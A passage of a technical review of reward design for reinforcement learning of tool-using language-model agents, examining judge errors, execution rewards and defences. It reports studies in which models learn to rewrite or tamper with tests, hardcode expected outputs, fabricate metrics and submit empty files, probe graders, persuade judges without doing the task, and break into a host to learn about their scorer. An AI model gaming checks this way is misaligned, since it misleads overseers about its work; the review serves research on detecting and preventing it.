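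The method failed on one combination, scoring 3.4 points below the answer key. The Qwen model was overconfident there, and its answers were right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Requiring 27 votes fixed the problem, but choosing that number takes some labelled questions.

Short factual questions suit this method because a model tends to agree with itself when it is right. On hard problems, it may agree with itself on a wrong answer. In one mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 73% of the 2024 AIME problems. They also report that majority-vote rewards collapsed in several longer training runs. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Those votes came from the policy as it changed, whereas Yue and Vance collected votes once, before training, and trained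 for 120 steps.

### Rule-based checkers and valid formats

Rule-based checkers also systematically reject correct answers, usually because of format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote the reference answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one common checker's failures.

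Xin trained no models, but the arithmetic experiments suggest that rejecting correct answers over details like a full stop mainly slows learning, because a policy can leave the full stop out. If the correct answer is a set of numbers or a phrase, the policy can't avoid the awkward form, and the judge may reject every correct reply.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect training. Answers containing ordinary language caused the most false rejections. Early in training, the rule-based checker rejected every attempt on 50% of the questions, whereas language-model graders did so on only 35%. Under GRPO, the policy therefore learned nothing from many questions that it had sometimes solved.

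They then trained again with TinyV as a second check on the rules. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after training with and without it.

| Test | Rules only | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math (answers that are hard to check) | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

The average rose from 51.82 to 54.46, but nearly all of that gain comes from the first test, and the gain on the other three together is about 0.2 points. As with the capitals, the loss from false rejections falls mostly on one kind of question, and the average understates it. Two choices by Xu and colleagues may have enlarged the gain. They trained on questions where the rules were known to have rejected correct answers, and they used language models to grade HardVerify-Math, which may favour a policy trained with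 a similar grader.

Widespread false rejections can also damage a policy that has the option to abstain. On one of Yue and Vance's question sets, the answer key was applied by string match and rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers. Four of the six Qwen runs with that key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. With those words blocked, the four policies got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% before training, so unlike the capitals, these answers didn't come back.

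### What a test with tools would measure

Yue and Vance trained policies without tools and rewarded them for abstaining, whereas Tool-R1's policy has tools and its reward has no set credit for "I don't know". Tool-R1's judge also sees the reference answer. In the trivia experiments, policies trained with such a judge lost no correct answers about capitals at its ordinary threshold, but did when the judge was made very strict. Yue and Vance also checked whether judges rejected harmless answers to open-ended requests in a pattern, but the rejections didn't cluster by category, so they trained no model on those requests.

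If abstaining earns no credit, GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which the judge rejects every attempt. A judge that consistently rejects one kind of correct answer would then change the policy only if it accepted some other behaviour more often. With Tool-R1's half credit, that behaviour could be giving a vague answer. With a judge that has no reference answer, it could be giving an outdated fact from memory, because such a judge may assign a low probability to news more recent than its training data. Finding recent facts is a main reason to give a model a search tool.

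A comparable test would first grade the untrained policy's attempts with a trustworthy check and count the judge's false rejections by kind, such as the format of the answer, the age of the fact or the tool that found it. In the trivia experiments, a similar count predicted fairly well which kinds of question Llama would give up on under strict judges (a rank correlation of 0.65), but did so poorly under more lenient ones (0.14).

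The researchers would then train two sets of policies with the same number of false rejections. In one set, the rejections would all fall on one kind of task, such as questions about spreadsheets, and in the other they would be spread randomly across tasks. On new tasks, the researchers would measure the success rate for each kind of task, how often the policies still opened spreadsheets, how many rounds they used and how often they submitted vague answers.

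The equivalent of blocking "I don't know" would be to start an attempt with the tool call that the policy now avoids. If the policy then finished the task, training would have changed only its choice of tool, but if it failed, it would have lost the skill. Such a test needs many tasks of each kind. The test of capitals alone used 335 questions, about twice as many as GAIA's public validation set contains.

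## Does the code-execution term prevent gaming or add to it?

Tool-R1's two code scores count the blocks of code that parse and run. The judge's mistakes don't affect these scores, so a policy can't raise them by fooling the judge. But they reward code that runs, whether or not it helps, so a policy can earn them even when its answer is wrong. There is little published evidence of policies gaming this kind of score. There is much more evidence about tests that check whether a program is correct, and policies have exploited those tests when they were weak or when the policy could edit them.

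### Code that runs and answers that are right

Code can run without error and still submit a wrong answer. Tool-R1's policy can submit answers only through code, so a reply that stops before submitting one gives the judge nothing to accept. But a line of code that runs without error and submits an empty answer still earns the full reward of 1.6 if the judge accepts it.

The code scores then give the empty answer a higher reward than honest work. An honest attempt that runs ten blocks of code, two of which crash, and reaches the right answer earns 1.54. If only the answer counted, it would tie with the empty answer at 1. In a group of eight, suppose the judge accepts the empty answer and three honest ones and rejects four honest ones. If all the honest attempts have the same two crashes, the empty answer gets an advantage of +1.09 and the accepted honest ones get +0.97. The difference is small,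 but it always favours the empty answer.

### When every answer in the group is wrong

The code scores have the most effect when the judge gives every attempt the same grade. The table below applies the formula from Zhang and colleagues' Tool-R1 to four invented attempts, all with wrong answers that the judge rejects.

| Wrong attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses in one clean block | 0.60 | +0.90 |
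| Runs five clean blocks | 0.60 | +0.90 |
| Writes four blocks that parse, two of which run | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Writes four blocks, two of which parse and one of which runs | 0.30 | −1.51 |

The average reward is 0.4875 and the standard deviation is 0.124. If only the answer were rewarded, all four attempts would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them. Adding the code scores makes training reinforce the two tidy attempts, including their wrong answers, and it reinforces the guess as strongly as the five-step search.

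When the judge gives every response in a group the same grade, lowering the weight on the code scores wouldn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the rewards would be 0.06, 0.06, 0.045 and 0.03, but the advantages would be the same. The weight matters only when the judge's grades also differ within the group. In a variant that doesn't divide, such as Dr. GRPO, the advantages would shrink in proportion to the weight.

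When the judge accepts every answer, the rewards become 1.60, 1.60, 1.45 and 1.30, but the advantages don't change. Training therefore discourages a correct answer with messy code as strongly as it discouraged the wrong one.

Tool-R1's filter keeps only groups of 16 with 4 to 12 passes, which removes most of these groups. Suppose a group just qualifies, with four right answers that have clean code, and the 12 wrong answers receive rewards of 0.60 (six of them), 0.45 (three) and 0.30 (three). The right answers then get advantages of +1.69, and the wrong ones get −0.34, −0.64 and −0.94 respectively. Training now discourages all the wrong attempts, but the tidy ones least.

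Choosing moderately hard questions in advance also helps. If the policy solves a question one time in five, 16 fresh attempts will all be wrong only about 3% of the time, compared with about 17% for eight attempts. But if all 16 answers are wrong and a lenient judge accepts four, the filter keeps the group, and the code scores help decide which wrong answers training favours. A developer who copied Tool-R1's reward without its filter would not have the filter's protection at all.

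### The case for rewarding code that merely runs

Some developers want the training signal that these groups provide. *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast programs, starts from the problem that nearly all early attempts at hard tasks fail. If every failure gets the same score, GRPO can't tell which attempts came closer. The method therefore scores failures by how far they got:

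- no program in the reply: −0.05
- a program that doesn't compile: 0
- a program that compiles but crashes: +0.05
- a program that runs but gives the wrong output: +0.10

In a group with one failure of each kind, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so a program with the wrong output gets a strong push even though these amounts look small.

The ranking is reasonable for programming, since a correct program has to compile and run, and tests can identify a correct program. It suits a research agent less well. A search that crashes because of a misspelled argument may need only one correction to find the answer, while a search that returns an irrelevant page may bring the agent no closer to it. Once nearly all of an agent's code runs, the code scores also can't help it choose between wrong answers.

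### When the judge is noisy

Misgrading weakens the judge's influence on the reward but leaves the code scores at full strength. If the judge only accepts or rejects, it gives a right answer J more reward on average than a wrong one, while the code scores still range from 0 to 0.6. This illustration comes from the formula, not from an experiment.

Suppose the judge accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.55. A right answer with no working code would earn 0.80 on average. A wrong answer with clean code would earn 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85. In general, the wrong answer expects more whenever

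J < (code score of the wrong attempt) − (code score of the right attempt)

The threshold is 0.6 for a right answer with no working code. The table also gives thresholds for more realistic attempts.

| Code in the right attempt | Its code score | A clean wrong answer expects more if J is below |
|---|---|---|
| No working code (can't submit in Tool-R1) | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 of 10 blocks parse, 1 of those 3 runs | 0.19 | 0.41 |
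| 4 of 5 blocks parse, 2 of those 4 run | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| All 10 blocks parse, 8 run | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Nobody has published J for Tool-R1's judge. For the final-answer judge in the August 2025 audit of agents, J would be about 0.31 if half the answers were right. With that judge, a wrong answer with clean code would score higher than a right answer only if the right answer came with very messy code.

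The more likely harm is that the policy stops bothering to search. A ten-step search in which two blocks crash scores 0.06 less for its code than a one-line guess, so it pays off only if

J × (gain in the chance of being right) > 0.06

The search has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 6 percentage points with a perfect judge, and by more than 19 with a judge whose J is 0.31. If the search is messier, with a code score of 0.39, these thresholds rise to 21 and 68 points. Noise in the judge thus increases the penalty for each crash relative to the reward for finding the answer.

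There is no sign that this happened in Tool-R1, whose accuracy rose slightly when Zhang and colleagues added the code scores. But they don't report how many steps the policy took before and after training, so they could have missed a drift towards shorter attempts on some questions.

### Cheap ways to a high execution rate

A policy has at least three ways to get a high execution rate without doing better work. It can write code that does nothing, write code that hides its own errors, or write less code.

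*CodeDance* (2025) describes training a model to answer questions about images by writing and running Python. With a simple reward for each successful tool call, the model sometimes wrote blocks containing only comments, which counted as successful calls but contributed nothing to the answer. The evidence is an illustrated failure case, which shows that a policy can find this loophole but not how quickly or how often it does.

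Tool-R1's formula has the same loophole, since a block of comments parses and runs. If an attempt has two code blocks and one crashes, its code earns 0.45. If it added three blocks of comments, four of the five blocks would run and the code score would rise to 0.54. The ten-round limit caps this padding but doesn't prevent it.

The other two options remain inferences. A policy could write code that catches its own errors, so that a block would count as a success even if the step inside it failed, or it could write less code to avoid crashes. Published measurements of policies learning to do either under an execution reward are hard to find. Li and colleagues only hypothesized that their penalty for failed code led to overly simple programs, and they left it out of their default experiments. The nearest measured case is the drop in tool calls under one version of Ma and colleagues' reward,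 but that version scored the quality of each call, not whether it ran.

A rising execution rate is weak evidence of gaming by itself, since the rate also rose in Li and colleagues' main experiments, which didn't reward successful execution. If the model were gaming the reward, the execution rate would rise while accuracy stayed flat, and its code blocks would become fewer, shorter or emptier.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

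Tests check what a program produces, so a policy can't pass them by adding a comment. But they cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass.

Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of how often tests accept wrong programs. Giving HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests for MBPP accepted 15.30% of an untrained model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the longer tests also rejected some correct programs.

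Larger software tasks have the same weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan searched for wrong fixes that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. An automated attacker found one on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Language models wrote new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of these were defective and rejected the correct fix.

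Weak tests err by accepting incorrect programs, which appears to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a policy trained at a J of 0.3 scored 14.6 when the errors were mostly false positives and 16.0 when they were mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

A gap in the tests matters more when the policy can exploit it on many tasks. The gaps in MBPP's tests did little harm because each affected only one problem. Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a gap that affected a whole set of tasks. The model had to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were right. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that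 the training reward diverged from the true reward at about step 250, and that the difference was 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500.

### Graders that the policy can edit

In these examples, the policy could not change the tests. A coding agent often works in the same folder as the tests that grade it, and if it can change them, it can pass without exploiting a gap in what they check.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures gaming in a small environment built for that purpose. The policy must combine a list of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It receives two Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. A separate program computes the true reward by checking the answer against the original puzzle, and this reward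 is not used in training.

Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO in this environment. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to pass the test without solving the puzzle, and their true reward stopped improving. The other six got better at the puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues later examined the 3-billion-parameter model, they found that it gamed the test in 60.7% of its attempts, each time by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

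The other six models were less resistant than they seemed. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's worked examples before reinforcement learning, so Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, tampered with the test, which o4-mini occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution. After fine-tuning on these examples, the models still hardly ever cheated. But within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, were exploiting the test. At their peak they did so in 80% to 90% of attempts, and their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to exploit the test.

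The models cheated in ways that followed their fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test to accept anything, a method found among o4-mini's examples, in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most likely next token. A higher share of bad examples also made the gaming start sooner. Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and raised the share to 5%, 10% and 20% for three smaller models. Llama-3.2-3B's gaming rate, which had stayed below 20% after the original fine-tuning, ended at about 80% at all three shares.

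The models also gamed tests on other programming problems, this time by writing the expected outputs into their solutions instead of rewriting the test. Khalifa and colleagues showed them up to three tests per HumanEval problem and had another language model flag solutions written only to satisfy those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 4% before any training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The flagging model's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increases are large.

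The instructions may have encouraged the behaviour. They required an edited version of both files and told the model that it would be rewarded only if the test passed, which a model could read as permission to change the test. The result is still evidence of what training does, since real instructions can be just as loose. A later study, *Right in the Right Way* (2026), used the same environment and also found that a model trained only on whether the test passed quickly learned to exploit it.

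### When honest rewards are scarce

The reward in Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) is closer to Tool-R1's because it combines a score for well-formed code with a score for correctness. The policy received 0.5 if its program compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The tasks were medium and hard LeetCode problems, which are short programming puzzles. In one condition, the policy could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although its instructions didn't suggest this.

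Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went through the same stages in all five repeated runs. For about ten steps, many of their attempts rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests contained real checks that the models' programs couldn't pass. The models then mostly stopped tampering and attempted the problems. At about step 25 they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with code that couldn't fail, and soon most of their attempts did this.

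| Model | Could rewrite the tests in training | Attempts that tampered, when allowed | LeetCode problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

Wu and Tang measured honest solving with the tests locked, so the last column shows the true reward. Phi-4-mini's HumanEval score was also lower, at 57.3% compared with 68.2% after training with locked tests, so the loss of skill extended beyond the training problems.

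To find out why the models went back to tampering, Wu and Tang varied how hard it was to succeed honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never resumed tampering, while Llama still solved few and did resume. They also limited how many correct solutions per step could influence training. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that bogus replies spread only on hard problems, although the loophole and the tasks were quite different.

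The 0.5 reward for compiling didn't prevent any of this. A tampered attempt could earn it as easily as an honest one, and while most attempts failed their tests, it was the only score that could distinguish them. Wu and Tang didn't train a version without it, so its effect is unknown. They describe the write access as a deliberate stress test and say that restricting permissions would ordinarily be the simpler fix.

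### Agents with more tools

Evidence from larger systems suggests that such loopholes arise without anybody planting them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists the problems that its developers found in a training pipeline for coding agents before they added defences. Agents searched the project's saved history, where they could find the finished solution, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. They edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and downloaded the reference solution at a rate of 1.9%. Other faults didn't depend on the agent's choices. In 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the correct solution, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done, and an incompletely installed project could make good work fail. These figures measure how often the problems occurred in a working pipeline, but not how much such rewards changed the agents.

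Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 finished models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step work with a command line, Python and files. The tasks included building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. The models were not trained on these tasks, so the results reflect their earlier training. A program the agent could not access recalculated the right answers, and a rule-based check searched the logs for shortcuts, so Thaman could score correctness and cheating separately.

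In one task, an agent had to train and evaluate a small model. The submission checker confirmed only that the report contained the right kinds of numbers and that a model file existed. The agent read the checker, made up plausible numbers, submitted an empty model file and passed every automated check. Like an execution rate, the checker measured whether the output had the right form.

The share of attempts that used a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The cleanest comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. V3 shares that base, but all of its later training was different, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap. The low rates also deserve caution. Thaman describes ten instances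 of each kind of task per model, with six steps each. One shortcut in those 60 steps would be 1.7%, so rates as low as 0.4% for one kind of task must come from a larger pool of attempts.

The models took more shortcuts when honest work was harder. Thaman made the tasks harder by adding data, tightening limits and including misleading files, but kept the available shortcuts the same. The typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's shortcut rate rose, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates also rose sharply in linked sequences of five or more tasks, where the agent first had to produce work that it couldn't check itself.

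Thaman restricted which files the agent could read, protected the files used for grading and made the checks stricter. The share of attempts with a shortcut fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter boundaries around the grader reduced shortcuts by 41.5%, the most of any single change, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

An agent may also look for information about its grader. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents were not being trained at the time, so no reward was reinforcing the behaviour.

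## Which changes to the judge or the reward reduce gaming?

Researchers have retrained judges, changed what the judges read, given them tools, corrected rewards for known error rates, and added a second model that penalizes cheating. Several of these defences do well on a fixed set of answers. Training a policy is a harder test, because its answers shift towards whatever the judge still accepts. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives this way, each with one task or a few models. No training study yet covers checking agents' work.

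### Retraining the judge on empty replies

After their policy collapsed into writing "Thought Process:", Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject such replies. They started from 160,000 graded answers that an earlier project had used to train a judge. For a random 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution to the question, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. A typical example is that the solver must find the average of some donations. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples and called the resulting judges Master-RM.

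The table shows how often each judge accepted the ten empty replies from the audit described earlier and how accurately it graded ordinary answers on two versions of VerifyBench.

| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest | Accuracy, standard set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Same model, 160,000 graded answers (Multi-sub RM) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% | 82.50% |
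| Same model, plus 20,000 truncated replies (Master-RM 7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% | 84.40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all 180,000 examples (Master-RM 32B) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% | 86.80% |

The truncated replies did no visible harm to ordinary grading. The judge also learned from them to reject bare punctuation, even though they were all sentences and none matched the ten test replies.

Most of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples, though, which cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1% before the truncated replies were added. Their labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two-thirds of empty replies, but they probably helped because they contained real attempts, which that model grades well. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always help. The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned accepted more bogus replies afterwards, so adding truncated replies is a low-effort precaution.

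An acceptance rate of 2.9% is probably low enough to be safe. On the hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs, judges accepted about 21% of all attempts early in training. With that average, a reply accepted 2.9% of the time would get a mean advantage of (0.029 − 0.21) / √(0.21 × 0.79) = −0.44, so GRPO would discourage it. But Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against Master-RM, and a policy could find a reply that gets accepted and is unlike any of their ten strings.

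The closest test in training comes from *AdvJudge-Zero*, whose runs collapsed half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, *AdvJudge-Zero* searched for short strings that flipped the judge's verdict, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen on two datasets recurred. A new search against the fine-tuned judges still found strings that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A string with a 31% acceptance rate would succeed more often than an honest attempt on problems where the judge accepts only 21% of attempts. The developer may therefore have to repeat the search and the fine-tuning. The evidence covers only one pairing of policy and judge.

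### Larger judges, written reasoning and votes

Choosing a larger judge avoids retraining, but Zhao and colleagues found that size isn't a reliable defence against gaming. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts barely agreed with those of human graders (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 14-billion-parameter model agreed with humans as well as the 72-billion one did, at 0.88, and was much harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters, though the finding concerns one family of models from 2024.

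They also asked judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict and took the majority of five such verdicts. The table shows how often, on average, these judges accepted empty replies, compared with a judge that answered yes or no immediately.

| Questions | 72B, immediate | 72B, reasoning and votes | 7B, immediate | 7B, reasoning and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 34.6% |
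| General reasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.6% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

The large judge improved on three sets and got worse on two, while the small one got worse on all five. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it can't fully separate their effects, but the effect of voting can be roughly estimated. If five independent votes each accept a reply with probability 0.3, the majority accepts it 16% of the time, and if each accepts it with probability 0.8, the majority accepts it 94% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens a judge's existing tendency. It couldn't have raised the small judge from 12.8% to 87.6%, so the written reasoning must have caused most of that increase.

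Votes from different judges have a similar limit, because the judges in a jury often share their mistakes.

### Hiding the question

Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's instructions to find out why judges accept empty replies, but the change also works as a defence. Besides the drops described earlier, it cut the share of empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the set covering several subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on all five sets. The change requires no extra resources and shortens the judge's instructions.

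Hiding the question from the judge is useful only if the judge can grade without it. The change helped the large judge far less on the general reasoning questions, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics but caution that grading in other subjects often requires the question. Tool tasks often require it too. In the Tool-R1 example about Eliud Kipchoge, the question asked for thousands of hours, and the reference answer was 17. A policy that submitted "17,000 hours" would be right, but a judge that hadn't seen the question would have good reason to reject it. Hiding the question can therefore reduce false positives but add false negatives. A rule that rejects submissions with no content before they reach the judge would avoid adding false negatives, though it would stop only the kinds of reply that its author had thought of.

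Nobody in this audit trained a policy against a judge with the question hidden.

### Judges trained to reason

Asking a general-purpose judge to reason is different from training one to do it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared trained judges that reason with trained judges that don't, using each kind to train policies. The tasks were open-ended requests with no reference answer, so correctness couldn't determine the score.

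The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as the truth. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its judgments of about 164,000 examples. Some learned to predict the score directly. Others also learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, and the researchers then trained these further with GRPO, which mainly stopped them from producing malformed output. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, scoring the policies with the gold judge during training.

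Direct judges and reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge about equally well on fixed answers, but they gave very different results in training. The best direct judge, with 14 billion parameters, had an agreement score of 87.82, and a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters had 89.34. Every policy trained with a direct judge ended up gaming it, with the policy's reward near the maximum of 9 while its gold score fell. Larger direct judges only delayed this. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a list of criteria for each request raised its agreement to 89.72, above that of the reasoning judge, but the policies still gamed it. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent gaming either.

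Policies trained with the reasoning judges kept improving on the gold judge's scores. The result depended on two conditions:

- The judge had to learn from the gold judge's reasoning. Judges trained to reason by GRPO alone reached agreement scores of 85.10 and 85.99, and policies gamed them.
- The reasoning had to be long. A judge that wrote 43 tokens on average allowed more gaming than one that wrote 200, and neither matched the one that wrote 982.

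But the high gold scores were misleading. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. When Liu and colleagues read the replies, they found that the policies had learned to persuade the judges that a reply was good without doing what the user had asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't fix it. The smaller reasoning judge had learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, so the policies could find those weaknesses through it.

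Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. The experiments used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. When the judge compared pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time, training took about six times as long.

This has limited implications for Tool-R1, because its judge has a reference answer. A reference makes the judge much harder to persuade when a question has a single right value, but it helps less when the answer is a report or an explanation.

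### Judges that run code or search

A judge that reasons only in text can miscount or rely on outdated facts. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a system built at Google and Emory University that can write and run Python before it decides. In one example, the user wanted a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. A text-only judge counted 23 in the first of two letters and rejected it. TIR-Judge ran a short program, found 58, and correctly preferred that letter to the second, which contained lower-case words.

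TIR-Judge is itself a tool-using policy, and its own training reward combines correctness with code execution. For each example, the judge must pick the better of several replies or score them in the right order:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 if the code and format are both clean)

R_c is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The code counts as clean only if the judge uses at most three blocks and every block runs without error. A right verdict earns 1 with clean code and 0.1 with one crash, while a wrong verdict earns 0 regardless of its code. For safety questions and general chat, the judge gets full credit only if it uses no tools.

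This gate stops rewarding wrong answers whose code runs cleanly, which Tool-R1's formula allows, but it punishes crashes severely. It gives the four attempts used earlier to compare reward designs rewards of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65. Training would therefore discourage the correct answer whose code partly failed. That is probably acceptable for a judge that needs one short program per verdict, but it would do more harm to a research agent that often learns from failed calls.

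Training improved the judge's accuracy, while access to Python alone made almost no difference. On a benchmark of paired replies, Qwen3-8B picked the correct one 65.5% of the time without the interpreter, 65.7% with the interpreter but no training, and 75.7% after training without examples from a stronger model. The increase over the original model was 22.4 points on following instructions, 13.8 on mathematics and 11.0 on code, but only 2.8 and 1.2 on the two sets that test knowledge, where there is often nothing to compute. A judge that Xu and colleagues trained on the same data without the interpreter was less accurate on reasoning and instructions than the one trained with it, and slightly more accurate on chat and safety.

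Search tools let a judge look up facts it doesn't know. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to search Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature before comparing two long answers. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and, only when the verdict was correct, up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools.

OpenReward also trained versions that gave tool credit even when the verdict was wrong, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between a gate and a plain sum. Those judges searched excessively because they could earn credit for suitable searches regardless of the verdict. With no tool credit at all, the judge hardly searched and guessed instead, and its accuracy dropped. The same reasoning applies to Tool-R1's execution terms, although OpenReward gave credit for picking a suitable tool, not for running code without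 error.

The judge was 91.33% accurate on the researchers' own test sets, compared with 63.23% for Claude Opus 4.1 using tools, but those sets favour it. In both the training and test data, the better answer came from a model that could read a source document and the worse one from the same model without it, so a trained judge could learn to tell the two apart without checking facts. On two outside benchmarks it averaged 78.54%, slightly above the 78.14% of a text-only judge trained on far more data.

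### Would such judges suit tool-use attempts?

Judges with tools could catch errors that Tool-R1's judge can't detect, which matters most when there is no reference answer. In the NumPy example, a judge with a browser could open the issue and find that the submitted date belonged to the wrong event. For a spreadsheet question, a judge with Python could recompute the total.

The tool-using judges TIR-Judge and OpenReward have not been used as live rewards in their studies. Both compare finished replies without a reference answer, and neither was tested on an agent's full attempt, including its code, tool outputs and dead ends. Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to pick the best of several candidate answers, which gained 3.9 to 6.7 points over a text-only judge on difficult benchmarks. They leave training a policy with it to future work. Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to choose preferred replies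 from an existing collection, then trained policies on those choices. A 7-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on three tests rose from 45.93% to 48.03%, compared with 47.11% when a text-only judge made the choices. Because the replies were fixed, the policy had no opportunity to adapt to the judge's mistakes.

Comparing every pair of attempts also takes a lot of computation in GRPO. A group of 8 attempts has 28 pairs, and a group of 16 has 120. If the judge ran code three times for each pair, one update on one question could take 360 program runs with a group of 16.

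A tool-using judge could also confirm the policy's mistake if both read the same misleading page. Tool-R1 already has a mild form of this problem, because one small model both summarizes search results and grades answers. A judge that opens files or runs code supplied by the policy gives the policy a new way to affect the grade, so the judge would need a separate, locked environment.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

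All the defences so far try to reduce the judge's mistakes. Cai and colleagues instead adjust the training to allow for them. They assume that the judge accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate FP and rejects right ones at a fixed rate FN, whatever the answer looks like.

Their *backward correction* replaces the judge's verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

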